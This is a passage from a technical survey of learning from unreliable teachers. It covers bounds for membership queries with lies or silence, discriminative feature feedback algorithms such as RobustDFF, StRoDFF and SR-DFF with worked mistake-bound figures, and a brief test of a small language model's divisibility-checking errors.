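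If the teacher is silent about a fixed share ε of the membership queries, then k = εQ, where Q is the number of queries, and the first bound becomes Q ≤ n(m + εQ). For ε = 5% and ten features, this gives at most 20m queries. With twenty features and the same ε, nε reaches 1 and the inequality no longer limits Q. The second bound, for lies, likewise stops limiting Q once one answer in 4,200 is wrong.

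These thresholds come from upper bounds, so a better algorithm might improve on them. But the factor of n is at least partly unavoidable when the learner can only ask membership queries. Angluin and colleagues consider rules with a single combination, for which nk + n + 1 queries are enough when there are n features and an adversary withholds k answers. With 20 features and 21 withheld answers, this upper bound is 441 queries, and the adversary can force the learner to ask at least 210.

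### A simple rule with a list of exceptions

Angluin and colleagues also suggest treating wrong answers as exceptions to the rule being learned. Suppose the concept is a short rule and the teacher gives wrong answers about ten animals. All the answers then fit a second rule, which is the original with those ten animals as exceptions. If the second rule is not much longer than the first, a learner designed for a perfect teacher can learn it.

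They turn this into a method for any class in which adding exceptions lengthens a rule at most polynomially.

1. Run the ordinary learner and pass its questions to the teacher.

2. Save every counterexample. If the learner later asks about one of them, use the saved label instead of asking the teacher.

3. If a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, the teacher lied about that example. Restart the learner, but keep the saved counterexamples.

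Until a lie is discovered, everything the learner has heard fits the rule formed by the concept and its exceptions. That rule belongs to the class, so the learner must either finish or find a contradiction within its usual time limit for a rule of that length. Each restart permanently removes one possible lie, so k lies cause at most k restarts.

The added length depends on how the learner writes the rule. In a decision tree, which classifies an example by a series of yes-or-no tests, each exception adds at most n tests, where n is the number of features. Ten exceptions over twenty features add at most 200 tests. The method also works for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it.

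For DNF rules that may also forbid features, the bound is (mn + 1)k combinations, or 1,010 for the rule in the table. To exclude one animal from a combination, the rule must require other animals to differ from it in the first feature, or the second, and so on, and each alternative can need its own combination. In *The DNF exception problem*, Mubayi, Turán and Zhao (2006) ask whether an efficient algorithm can rewrite a rule to exclude a given list of examples without changing how it classifies any others. Dasgupta and Sabato later connected this problem to teachers who explain, and noted that the exact growth in the rule's length was still unknown.

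Monotone DNF rules cannot represent such exceptions. If being venomous is enough to make an animal dangerous, the rule cannot exempt a harmless venomous shrew. Angluin and colleagues therefore keep the exceptions in a separate table, which adds only its own length to the size of the representation.

A learner with such a table must decide whether a counterexample belongs in it or shows that the rule is wrong. If the table can hold at most k exceptions, the learner rejects a combination only once more than k harmless counterexamples contradict it, because they cannot all be exceptions. With correct answers to both kinds of query, the learner needs on the order of mn² + kn³ membership queries and at most about m²n²k³ equivalence queries. The bound on equivalence queries is far larger than for a teacher who lies, perhaps because the exceptions are part of what the learner must find.

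### Is a lie worse than silence?

A learner that can handle wrong answers can also handle missing ones, since it can replace each "I don't know" with an arbitrary answer. In 1997 it was an open question whether every class that is efficiently learnable with missing answers is also efficiently learnable with wrong ones.

Even without wrong answers, a teacher's silence can greatly increase the number of questions a learner must ask. A learner that hears "I don't know" can continue along two paths, one for each possible answer, but k silences may then produce 2ᵏ paths. Angluin and colleagues construct a class for which this growth is unavoidable. In this class, the answers to the first few questions tell the learner where to look next. In the extreme case, twenty questions are enough with a perfect teacher, but a teacher who withholds those first answers forces the learner to ask more than a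 million.

They also construct a class that takes more queries to learn when the teacher lies than when the teacher stays silent. Each concept selects k of m items and includes a matching code. If the teacher is silent about some items, the learner knows to check those, and needs only m membership queries and then at most 2ᵏ equivalence queries. A teacher who answers "no" to everything gives no such hint, so the learner may have to try almost every selection. With m = 20 and k = 4, the learner needs at most 36 queries if the teacher is silent but may need 4,844 if the teacher lies. Both numbers grow exponentially with k, however, so this class does not settle the open question.

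### Questions near the boundary

Random silences and a fixed number of lies are both poor models of human teachers, who tend to have trouble with borderline cases. Angluin and colleagues report that Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to train a program on handwritten digits. The program typically asked about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

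Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, allow wrong answers only near the concept's boundary and assume that typical examples lie elsewhere. Under these conditions, their extension of the algorithm Lang and Baum used can learn the intersection of two halfspaces.

*Active learning* usually avoids artificial blurs by letting the learner choose from real, unlabelled examples. But a learner that asks about the examples it finds hardest may waste its questions on those where the teacher is also unsure. If the teacher mislabels a certain kind of example 48% of the time, the learner needs on the order of 2,500 labels to find out which answer is more common. Choosing that answer over the other lowers the error on those examples by only 4 percentage points.

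Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids this by letting the learner abstain and counting each abstention as a fixed fraction of an error, somewhat below the 50% error rate of a coin toss. If the fraction is 40%, the learner only needs to estimate the error rate to within about 10 percentage points, which takes on the order of 100 labels. The number of labels needed for an excess error of α then grows with a power of log(1/α). Zhu gives an efficient algorithm that achieves this with no cap on the flip rates, whereas earlier guarantees mostly relied on low-noise assumptions such as Massart's.

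Suppose the teacher with a 5% error rate is always right about 90% of examples and tosses a coin for the rest. Any rule that always answers has an observed error of at least 5%. If abstaining carries a 40% penalty, a learner that abstains only on the coin-toss examples and is right elsewhere has an average penalty of 4%. That is below 5%, but the learner has not found the concept on those examples. If it must always answer, the exponential saving no longer applies.

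### When the learner makes the mistakes

*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the teacher is always right but the learner makes mistakes when checking whether an example fits a rule. If the rule is "prime numbers", for instance, the learner may wrongly conclude that 27 fits it. The chance of a mistake can depend on both the rule and the example.

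A learner that discards a rule after one failed check can lose the right one permanently. If 5% of its checks are wrong, independently, the right rule survives twenty examples only 36% of the time. A learner that counts successful checks does much better. The right rule passes 19 of the 20 on average, while a rival that fits half the examples passes about ten. Repeating a check can also help, as it would not with a persistent teacher, because a second check of the same example may give a different result.

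The teacher can help by choosing examples that are easy to check. Suppose the concept is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "prime numbers". It could present 27 as a positive example, but a learner might mistake 27 for a prime. Presenting 13 as a negative example is safer, because nearly all learners would recognise it as prime. Telle and colleagues look for small sets of examples that lead the learner to a nearly correct rule with high probability.

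A learner that makes mistakes in 5% of its checks may identify the right rule perfectly and still misclassify 5% of new examples when it applies the rule itself. More teaching examples cannot remove this error.

To test whether checking errors affect learning in practice, they used GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI. They first measured how often it was wrong about whether each number up to 1,000 is divisible by 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17, asking about each pair of number and prime twenty times. They then gave it numbers divisible by exactly one of the five primes and asked which prime it was, a hundred times per number. For numbers with low checking error, the model chose the wrong prime less than 10% of the time, and often never. For many numbers with high checking error, it was wrong more than half the time, but it made few mistakes on others, possibly because it can recognise a multiple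 of 5 without checking the harder primes.

The relationship was weaker when the model needed two numbers to identify the prime, one that the prime divides and one that it does not. Telle and colleagues used a weak model with minimal reasoning because stronger models made almost no mistakes on these checks.

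## Explanations from a fallible teacher, 2018 to 2020

A learner who gets only yes-or-no answers has to test features one at a time, for example by asking about an animal without its stripes, then without its claws. A teacher can spare the learner this work by naming the feature that matters. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) formalized this kind of explanation in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* and proved that it lets a learner quickly find rules that seem intractable to learn from labels alone. They assumed a teacher who never makes mistakes, and in 2020 Dasgupta and Sabato extended the model to a teacher who sometimes does.

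Learning takes place in rounds:

1. A new example arrives, such as a seahorse.

2. The learner predicts its label and cites an earlier example with that label. It might answer "mammal, like the horse".

3. If the prediction is right, the teacher says nothing. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that tells the two examples apart, as in "no, a fish, because it lives in water".

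The teacher's feature only has to tell two groups apart, whereas earlier work had mostly asked teachers for features that predict a label, such as the word "filibuster" in an article about politics. Stripes are a poor sign of a zebra, because many animals have them, but they do tell a zebra from a horse. Similarly, living in water can separate a group of fish that includes the seahorse from a group of mammals that includes the horse, even though it does not separate all fish from all mammals, since whales also live in water.

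### Components and separating features

The model assumes that the examples fall into m groups, called *components*, and that all the examples in a component have the same label. For any two components with different labels, there is a *separating feature* that every example in one has and no example in the other has. "Land mammals" and "bony fish" could be two components, separated by "lives in water". Components with the same label may overlap. The learner does not know the components, and the teacher never has to list them, but each feature the teacher names must separate the whole component of the new example from the whole component of the cited one.

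Any decision tree with m leaves fits this description. The examples that reach a given leaf form a component, and the feature that separates two components is the one tested where the paths to their leaves divide. The description also fits any concept that gives each label a list of feature combinations, as long as any two combinations for different labels conflict on some feature, meaning that one requires it and the other forbids it.

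In principle, every concept fits as long as any two examples differ in at least one feature, because each example can be its own component. But m then equals the number of examples, and the learner cannot generalise to new ones.

### How the list of rules grows

The learner keeps a list of rules. Each rule belongs to an earlier example and consists of a label and some conditions. If a new example meets a rule's conditions, the learner predicts that rule's label and cites the example the rule belongs to. If no rule applies, the learner predicts the label of the first example.

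In one run reported by Dasgupta and colleagues, the first example was a frog, so the default was "amphibian". When a worm arrived, the learner called it an amphibian and cited the frog. The teacher answered "other" and named the feature "no backbone", so the learner added a rule that anything without a backbone is "other", like the worm. Later, a termite matched this rule. The teacher answered "insect" and named "six legs", so the learner narrowed the worm's rule to "no backbone and not six legs". It did not add a rule for termites, because it adds rules only when the default prediction is wrong.

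The number of mistakes is at most m², for three reasons.

1. A rule never excludes its own component. Each of its conditions comes from a feature that separates that component from another one, so the whole component meets it.

2. Each component therefore has at most one rule. A second would require an example from the component that failed to meet the first.

3. A rule has at most m conditions. It starts with one, and each further condition shuts out at least one of the m − 1 other components for good.

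Every mistake adds exactly one condition, and m rules with at most m conditions each allow at most m² conditions in total. The learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes, or 100 with ten components. This limit does not depend on the number of available features, |Φ|, because the learner uses only features that the teacher has named. If the teacher uses only f different features, the limit falls to fm. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this algorithm can make at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, or 36 with ten components.

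### A test on 101 animals

The run with the frog was the paper's only experiment. It used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990), a database of 101 animals in seven classes. Dasgupta and colleagues described each animal by 21 yes-or-no features, apparently by splitting the number of legs into several features. Each time the learner was wrong, the experimenters picked the explanation at random from the features on which the two animals differed, rather than asking a person for one.

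The learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, and ended with eight rules and the default. It split the reptiles into a land group, represented by the tortoise, and a water group, represented by the sea snake. It also split the class "other" into two groups, represented by the worm and the lobster. Eight rules and a default imply at least nine components, so the theorem's bound would be at least 81 mistakes.

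Some of the random explanations were poor. To tell a housefly from a frog, the teacher named "not aquatic", where a person would probably have mentioned the wings. As a result, the learner's rule for insects covers any non-aquatic animal that no earlier rule covers. The learner also misclassified the sea snake twice. The first time, the sea snake matched the herring's rule, and the correction only narrowed that rule. The second time, the learner called it an amphibian by default, and only then gave it a rule of its own.

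This was a single run in one order, with no comparison to another method and no test on new animals. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one referee considered it merely illustrative. The same referee objected that the method leaves most of the work to the teacher, but accepted after the authors replied that naming a feature is not much harder than giving a label. Another referee doubted that m² mistakes would be tolerable in applications such as film recommendation, where m would be large because people like films for many different reasons. That referee also asked what happens when the teacher is imperfect, and whether any algorithm could beat m². Dasgupta and Sabato answered both questions two years later.

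### Exceptions, and exceptions that look alike

In the 2020 model, an example is an exception if its label contradicts the label of its component. If the new example or the cited one is an exception, the teacher's feature may also be misleading. If the label is correct but the feature fails to separate the two components, the algorithms can treat this as another exception. The learner can detect and ignore a feature that does not even distinguish the two examples.

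One exception can permanently damage the rules of the 2018 algorithm. Suppose the horse's rule covers all land mammals, and the teacher calls a cow a reptile because it "has horns". The learner adds "no horns" to the horse's rule, which now excludes goats and antelopes, and no later feedback removes that condition. If the cow had matched no rule, the learner would have created a new one for it with the label "reptile". Other mammals would keep matching this new rule, and if the number of features were unlimited, the rule could gain conditions indefinitely.

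Dasgupta and Sabato call exceptions *similar* if the teacher would name the same feature to separate them from the same correctly labelled example's component. Two mislabelled cows are worse than a mislabelled cow and a mislabelled bat, for example, because the teacher would name horns for both cows. In a fixed sequence, they allow at most k exceptions in total and at most s similar ones for any one feature and correctly labelled example. For independent draws, the exception rate ε replaces k, and a probability σ replaces s. The cap s never needs to exceed k. It may be much smaller if the errors are unrelated accidents, but someone who coordinates the errors can make all k similar.

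### Why the concept cannot simply absorb its exceptions

A learner could instead treat every label as correct and look for a more complicated concept that fits them all, as Angluin and colleagues did for some classes of rules in the 1990s. When the teacher also gives explanations, this approach can require as many components as there are features.

Suppose that animals have d yes-or-no features in every possible combination and that all of them are harmless, so one component covers them all. Now suppose the teacher calls one animal dangerous, the one with none of the features. Each component of harmless animals needs a feature that separates it from this animal, so all its members must share a feature. An animal with only stripes and an animal with only horns share none, so they must belong to different components. There are d animals with exactly one feature, so the harmless animals need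 at least d components, and the exception needs another.

With twenty features, one wrong label raises m from 1 to 21 and the limit on mistakes from 1 to 441. There is no limit if the number of features is infinite. Mubayi and colleagues had used the same case with no features for DNF rules. Excluding it from a rule that accepts everything leaves a rule with at least as many combinations as there are features. They also showed that excluding one case from a rule with m combinations can require nearly md/4 combinations.

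In this example, the 2018 algorithm would make at most twenty mistakes, far fewer than 441, because each mistake uses up a feature. But Dasgupta and Sabato prove that for other concepts with 21 components, every learner must make on the order of m² mistakes, even when the teacher is always right.

Their construction amounts to a puzzle in which a collector learns to recognise m families of beetles. Each pair of families has its own two markings, such as spots and stripes, and a coin toss decides which marking tells the two families apart. The first family has the chosen marking and the second does not. The collector sees one beetle for each pair, in random order, with spots but no stripes. The beetle belongs to the first family if the coin picked spots and to the second if it picked stripes, and its other markings rule out the remaining families.

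Unless the collector already knows how the coin fell for that pair, any answer is wrong at least half the time. Each correction names one marking, so it reveals only one of the m(m − 1)/2 coin tosses. Any learner therefore makes at least m(m − 1)/16 mistakes on average. With 21 components, this is about 26, far below 441, but both numbers grow as m². Randomization does not help the learner here. In *On the Importance of Randomization in Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Iverson, Lechner and Sabato (2026) show that it can make an unlimited difference with other classes of teachers.

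### Waiting for witnesses

Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm for a fixed sequence, RobustDFF, keeps the original m components and handles the exceptions separately. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, it can delete a rule, and it also differs in when it changes one.

1. A wrong default prediction creates a rule, as before, but the new rule has no conditions.

2. When a rule makes a wrong prediction, the learner adds one to a counter for the feature that the teacher named. The rule gains a condition only when that counter reaches s + 1. At most s of these witnesses can be exceptions, so at least one is genuine and the feature really does separate two components.

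3. If a rule reaches m conditions, the learner deletes it. A rule that started from a correctly labelled example never needs more than m − 1, one for each other component.

4. The learner also deletes a rule if too many of its mistakes remain unexplained. If the rule has c conditions, at most m − 1 − c other components can still reach it. The learner sets aside that many of the largest counters and adds up the rest. If the rule started from a correctly labelled example, the rest can only come from exceptions, so a total above k shows that the rule itself started from an exception.

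With s = 2, the mislabelled cow adds one to the horse rule's counter for horns but doesn't change the rule. The teacher would have to name horns two more times before the learner changed it, and the cap on similar exceptions means all three cases could not be wrong.

The learner therefore deletes only rules that started from exceptions. It creates at most m rules from correctly labelled examples and at most k from exceptions. Each rule makes at most (s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 1 wrong predictions, and one further mistake creates it. The total is at most

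(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2).

For ten components and twenty exceptions, this bound is 1,470 mistakes if s = 2 and 6,330 if s = 20. With no exceptions, it is 110, slightly more than the 2018 algorithm's 100. The bound does not depend on the number of features, unlike the 1990s bound for a teacher who lies in reply to membership queries.

Still, a student who knew the concept from the start would make only twenty mistakes. Part of the difference arises because the learner must make s + 1 mistakes before it adopts a correct condition. The rest comes mainly from the k bad rules, each of which can cause about k mistakes before the learner deletes it, so the bound grows as k². With s = 2, a twenty-first exception raises the bound by 80. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, reduced this growth from quadratic to linear.

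Whether an animal counts as an exception depends on how the components are defined. Several egg-laying mammals could be exceptions to ten components, or they could form an eleventh. If s stays at 2 and the new component accounts for one of the twenty exceptions, the bound rises from 1,470 to 1,530. If it accounts for two, the bound falls to 1,450, and if it accounts for five, to 1,222. The theorem holds for every valid definition of the components, provided the learner's settings for m, k and s are large enough for that definition.

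### When examples arrive at random

The RobustDFF bound is useless when examples are drawn independently, because the number of exceptions then grows with the length of the sequence. In n draws, k is about εn and s is about σn, so the bound grows as n². With the 5% teacher, ten components and σ = 0.5%, 1,000 examples include about 50 exceptions, at most about 5 of them similar, and the bound is 6,360 mistakes. For 10,000 examples, the bound is about 490,000. With this teacher and ten components, the bound exceeds the number of examples at every length, even if σ is zero.

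Much of the problem is that every exception may start a rule. StRoDFF, the version for independent draws, makes new rules harder to create. It adds one only if examples that matched no rule make up more than about 2ε of all examples since it last added a rule, plus a margin for chance that matters less as examples accumulate. For the 5% teacher, the threshold is about 10%. If unmatched examples make up less than that, the learner will probably keep giving them the default answer, even if it is wrong.

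The threshold is meant to ensure that correctly labelled examples start at least half of the new rules. Exceptions make up at most ε of all draws, and when the learner adds a rule, at least 2ε of draws lie outside the existing ones, so an example from outside is an exception at most half the time. Since correctly labelled examples can start at most m rules, Dasgupta and Sabato conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner creates at most 4m·log(4/δ) rules. For ten components and 95% confidence, the limit is about 175 rules, however long the sequence. RobustDFF's limit is 510 after 10,000 examples and about 50,000 after a million.

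This argument appears to have a gap. It treats the example that starts a rule as a random draw from everything outside the existing rules, but the algorithm starts a rule only when the default prediction for an example is wrong. Suppose the default is "amphibian" and most of the animals outside the rules are correctly labelled amphibians. The animals that the default gets wrong could then be mostly exceptions, which would start more than half of the new rules. The theorem may still be true, but the limit on the number of rules seems to need a further argument.

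StRoDFF also replaces the fixed caps k and s with ones that grow over time. For each rule, it calculates how many exceptions could plausibly have occurred since the learner created the rule, and for each feature, how many similar ones since the teacher first named it against that rule. According to the theorem, the share of wrong predictions over n examples is then at most of order

(σm + ε)·m·log(1/δ) + m²·log²(n/δ)/√n.

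The factor m·log(1/δ) reflects the number of rules. Each rule can be wrong on about a fraction ε of all examples before the learner has enough evidence to delete it, which explains the term εm. Each rule may also need up to m − 1 conditions, and for each condition the learner must wait until the witnesses outnumber the roughly σn similar exceptions. This explains the term σm². The last part of the formula covers the initial learning and the margins for chance, and shrinks towards zero as n grows.

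As the learner sees more examples, the error guarantee levels off at a multiple of the exception rate ε. That multiple is roughly m if similar exceptions are very rare and m² if all exceptions are similar. Under random label flips, by contrast, a learner's observed error could get arbitrarily close to ε.

For the 5% teacher with ten components, σ = 0.5% and 95% confidence, the part that does not shrink comes to 300%, ignoring the constant, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If the teacher is wrong only once in a thousand examples and σ is 0.01%, that part is about 6%, or sixty times the exception rate. Even then, the last part of the formula is about 9% after a trillion examples. The algorithm may do much better than these worst-case figures, but Dasgupta and Sabato report no experiments. It was not known whether the multiple of ε could be avoided until Sabato showed in a 2022 paper that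 it could.

### What the guarantees assume

Both algorithms need inputs that describe how unreliable the teacher is. RobustDFF takes upper limits on m, k and s, and StRoDFF takes m, ε, σ and δ. If the learner sets k too low, it may delete good rules, and if it sets s too low, it may adopt false conditions. Higher settings are safer but allow more mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato mention that an outer procedure could search for suitable values, but leave the details to a longer version of the paper. The theorem for StRoDFF also requires an exception rate of at most 25% and a δ of at most 1/e², or about 13.5%.

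The teacher must also be consistent, naming the same feature whenever the same two components come up. Someone who separates land mammals from fish by "lives in water" one day and "has fins" the next breaks this rule. Dividing the components further, according to the features the teacher uses, can restore consistency, but it raises m. Labels must be consistent too, so wrong labels are persistent errors, as in the work on membership queries.

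A single feature must separate any two components with different labels, but that feature can be a combination of others, and adding more features does not weaken the bounds. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* later dropped this requirement for a teacher who makes no mistakes. The learner must also be able to check every feature the teacher names on every later example. It can look these up in a database of animals, but for photographs it needs a reliable way to detect stripes or horns, and the theorems do not allow for detection errors.

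## Error that falls to the exception rate, 2022 to 2023

The error guarantee of StRoDFF, the 2020 algorithm for independent draws, levels off at a multiple of the exception rate. For the 5% teacher with ten components, that multiple is so large that the guarantee allows any error rate. Sabato improved on both 2020 algorithms in a paper first released in 2022 and presented at the AISTATS conference in 2023. The paper contains two fast algorithms whose mistake bounds grow only linearly with the number of exceptions, and a slow one whose error approaches the exception rate.

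Unlike the 2020 analysis, the new one sets no separate limit on similar exceptions, so coordinated errors are no worse than scattered ones.

### Deleting rules that grow too long

The first algorithm, SR-DFF (SR for "simple robust"), works on a fixed sequence of examples with at most k exceptions. It drops RobustDFF's counters and is nearly the same as the 2018 algorithm for a perfect teacher.

1. If an animal meets no rule's conditions, the learner predicts the label of the first example. If that is wrong, the learner creates a rule with the right label and no conditions.

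2. If a rule makes a wrong prediction, the learner immediately adds a condition that excludes animals with the feature the teacher named.

3. If a rule reaches m conditions, the learner deletes it.

One exception can therefore still damage a rule, as when the learner adds "no horns" to the horse's rule because of the mislabelled cow. But when a goat later matches no rule and the default is wrong, the learner creates a second mammal rule without that condition. The damaged rule either keeps predicting correctly for hornless animals or gains conditions until the learner deletes it.

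To count the mistakes, we call a rule sound if no exception started it or added a condition to it. As in the earlier proofs, there are at most m sound rules, and none needs more than m − 1 conditions, so the learner never deletes one. Each exception can make at most one rule unsound, because the learner changes only one rule per round. There are therefore at most k unsound rules and at most m + k rules in total.

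Each wrong prediction by a rule adds a condition to it. A rule that survives has made at most m − 1 wrong predictions, and a deleted rule has made m. Since the learner deletes at most k rules, Sabato arrives at a bound of

m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes. This count seems to omit the wrong default predictions that create rules. Suppose the components are mammals and fish, the first example is a horse, and the only exception is a cow that the teacher labels "fish". The learner calls the cow a mammal, which counts as a mistake, and creates a rule that calls everything a fish. That rule is wrong about a goat and then a dog, and the learner deletes it once it has two conditions. A trout arrives, the default is wrong again, and the new fish rule then misclassifies a cat. That makes five mistakes, but the formula allows only four. Adding one mistake for each of the m + k rules gives m² + (m + 1)k, which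 is still linear in k.

| Algorithm | 20 exceptions | 100 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustDFF, at most 2 similar exceptions | 1,470 | 14,190 |
| RobustDFF, all exceptions similar | 6,330 | 111,210 |
| SR-DFF, published bound | 290 | 1,090 |
| SR-DFF, including the mistakes that create rules | 320 | 1,200 |

*Upper bounds on the number of mistakes with ten components.*

RobustDFF's bound is higher because the learner waits for witnesses and is slow to delete bad rules. Exceptions can damage SR-DFF's rules, but each rule can make at most m wrong predictions before it is removed.

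### When the number of components is unknown

RobustDFF needed limits on m, k and s as inputs, while SR-DFF needs only a limit on m. If that limit is too high, the algorithm still works but its mistake bound grows. With twenty exceptions, raising the limit from 10 to 20 raises the published bound from 290 to 780. A limit that is too low is more dangerous, because the learner may repeatedly delete sound rules, and then its mistakes have no bound.

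Sabato also gives a version that needs no inputs and instead guesses m and k. It runs SR-DFF until the number of mistakes exceeds the bound for that guess, which shows that the guess was too low, and then restarts with another. The guesses for m double (1, 2, 4, ...), and those for k roughly double (0, 1, 3, 7, ...). The algorithm tries pairs with small bounds first to limit the mistakes made on a bad guess.

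If U is SR-DFF's bound for the true m and k, this version makes at most 32U·log₂²(8U) mistakes. For ten components and twenty exceptions, that raises the bound from 290 to about 1.2 million. The constants in the proof were barely optimized, so the actual increase in mistakes is probably much smaller.

The guarantee, like RobustDFF's, holds for every valid way of dividing the examples into components. Adding an eleventh component for egg-laying mammals lowers SR-DFF's published bound if that component accounts for at least four of the twenty exceptions. The version without inputs doesn't require choosing a description, because its guarantee applies to whichever one gives the lowest bound.

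### One component for each label

With SR-DFF, each exception can add about m mistakes. Sabato's second algorithm reduces this to a constant, but only if no two components have the same label. All mammals must then form one component, all fish another, and so on.

The algorithms differ when an animal matches no rule and the default is wrong. SR-DFF always creates a new rule. The second algorithm first checks whether it already has a rule with the right label. If it does, it removes from that rule one of the conditions that the new animal fails. If it doesn't, it creates a new rule with probability 1/(m − 1). The learner deletes a rule after 2m − 2 changes, counting both additions and removals.

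Suppose an exception has added "no horns" to the mammal rule. When a goat arrives, the learner sees that it is a mammal but that it fails the rule. All mammals belong to one component, so a correct condition would hold for all of them. "No horns" must therefore be wrong, and the learner can remove it and keep the rest of the rule.

This reasoning fails when components share labels. If land mammals and sea mammals are separate components, the horse's rule may correctly include "does not live in water". A dolphin is a mammal that fails this condition, but removing the condition would damage a correct rule. The learner can't tell whether the dolphin shows that the condition is wrong or belongs to a component without a rule. SR-DFF avoids the problem by creating a new rule every time, but each bad rule can then make as many as m wrong predictions.

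The expected number of mistakes of the second algorithm is at most

2m(m − 1) + 6k.

With ten components, the first term is 180. For each component, the learner makes nine mistakes on average before the random draw lets it create a rule, and up to nine more while it adds the correct conditions. The 6 in the second term has three parts:

- The exception itself may count as one mistake.

- The learner may need one more mistake to undo the change that the exception made, by removing a false condition or restoring a true one.

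- The exception may also help to push a good rule over the limit of 18 changes. Rebuilding that rule takes 18 mistakes on average, but at least 4.5 exceptions must have changed the rule before the learner deletes it, so each is responsible for at most four.

Exceptions that could start a rule lead to fewer mistakes. Only one in nine starts one, and the resulting rule causes at most 18 mistakes, an average of at most two for each of these exceptions.

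For ten components and twenty exceptions, this bound is 300, slightly worse than SR-DFF's published 290. With 100 exceptions, it is 780, compared with 1,090 for SR-DFF. With six or fewer components, the published SR-DFF bound is lower however many exceptions there are.

The restriction to one component per label is serious. In the test on the Zoo database, the 2018 learner needed two rules for reptiles and two for the class "other". Sabato left open whether some algorithm could, without this restriction, limit the additional mistakes to a constant number per exception. According to *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, nobody has proved a lower bound matching SR-DFF's upper bound, so a better algorithm may exist.

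### From a number of exceptions to a rate

When examples are drawn independently, a sequence of n examples contains εn exceptions on average. Because both new bounds are linear in k, dividing them by n gives a bound on the expected mistake rate:

- SR-DFF: m(m − 1)/n + mε

- One component per label: 2m(m − 1)/n + 6ε

The first term in each case comes from learning the components and shrinks as the sequence gets longer, while the second stays the same. With ten components and the teacher who is wrong only 5% of the time, the guaranteed error rates tend to 50% and 30%. The corrected count for SR-DFF gives 55%.

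These limits hold for long sequences, whereas RobustDFF's bound on the mistake rate grows with n. But the factor m makes SR-DFF's published bound useless for the 5% teacher when there are twenty or more components. With a teacher who is wrong once in a thousand examples, the guaranteed rates for ten components are 1% and 0.6%.

Both algorithms keep changing their rules indefinitely, so a late exception can damage a rule as badly as an early one, and the learner must repair or rebuild it. To bring the error down to the exception rate, the learner needs to settle on a rule that later exceptions can't change. The agnostic learner does this by choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements on a sample.

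That method works only if the class of rules is not too rich. Here, the teacher may use infinitely many features, so a learner that considered rules over all of them might never collect enough examples. Explanations can solve this by showing the learner which features to consider.

### Finding the features before the rule

Sabato's third algorithm first collects useful features and then looks for a good rule that uses only those. A property called *Feature Influence* makes this possible by measuring how much error the learner adds by restricting itself to the features it has found.

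Fix an exception rate ε, an excess error α and a permitted chance of failure δ. A learning problem has α-Feature Influence with mistake bound b and capacity d if some discovery procedure makes at most b mistakes and returns a set of features with two properties:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, some rule in the class that uses only these features has an observed error of at most ε + α.

2. The class never contains more than 2^d rules that use only these features.

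The first property ensures that the learner has not missed too much, and the second ensures that it can choose among the remaining rules with a finite sample. Neither property involves components, so the same approach could work with other kinds of feature feedback.

For components, Sabato uses ordered lists of at most m rules, each with a label and up to m − 1 conditions. An example gets the label of the first rule whose conditions it meets. Every concept with m components can be written as such a list.

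The discovery procedure works as follows.

1. The learner takes a new example, such as a horse, and finds out its label by making the default prediction.

2. It calls every following animal a mammal, like the horse, until the teacher corrects it. If the teacher says that a trout is a fish because it "lives in water", the learner records that feature.

3. It discards the horse, takes a new example and repeats the process.

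4. Once it has enough records, it keeps the features that make up at least a share β of them.

The learner treats a feature and its opposite, such as "lives in water" and "does not live in water", as the same feature. It makes at most two mistakes per record, one to learn the first animal's label and one to get the feature. Taking a new first animal each time makes the records independent, so their frequencies are reliable.

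How often a feature appears depends on how common the components it separates are. Leaving exceptions aside, suppose land mammals make up 30% of examples and bony fish 20%. The learner starts with a land mammal 30% of the time, and the round then ends with a bony fish at least 20% of the time, so this order contributes at least 6% of the records. The opposite order contributes at least another 6%, so "lives in water" makes up at least 12% of the records on average.

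In general, let P(G) be the probability of drawing an example from component G that is not an exception. If the sum of P(G) · P(G′) over all pairs of components that a feature separates is at least β, the feature's expected share of the records is at least 2β, twice the share required to keep it. By Bernstein's inequality, 6 ln(1/(2δβ))/β records are enough for the learner to keep all such features with probability at least 1 − δ.

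Exceptions can put misleading features on the list, but this does little harm. Each listed feature must make up at least a share β of the records, so the list has at most 1/β features, and the learner doesn't have to use them all. In SR-DFF, by contrast, the learner puts every feature the teacher names directly into a rule.

### The cost of missing a rare feature

The learner may miss features that separate only rare components. To see the effect, suppose it were given the components and built one rule for each, from the most common to the rarest. Each rule contains the features that separate its component from the others, except any the learner missed.

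A correctly labelled example from G now gets the wrong label only if it meets the rule of an earlier component G′ with a different label. That can happen only if the learner missed the feature separating G from G′, so P(G) · P(G′) is below β. Since G is the rarer of the two, P(G) is below √β. Each pair of components therefore adds less than √β to the error. With at most m²/2 pairs, the total is at most

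√β · m²/2.

The error on the exceptions is at most ε. For this argument, the class only needs to contain such a list, because the learner will later choose a rule that is about as good or better. The learner doesn't need to know the components or their order.

With ten components and β at one in 100 million, √β is 0.01% and the bound is 0.5%. If an example from component G gets the wrong label, G must make up less than √β of draws, however many other components it is confused with. Counting each component once instead of once per pair therefore lowers the bound to m√β, or 0.1% in this example.

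### Three stages

The full algorithm, for a sequence of n examples, has three stages.

1. The learner runs the discovery procedure and obtains a list of features.

2. It collects the next αn/4 examples with their labels. Its predictions during this stage are arbitrary, because it only wants the labels. It then finds the list of rules over the chosen features that disagrees with the fewest of them.

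3. It uses that list of rules for the rest of the sequence and never changes it.

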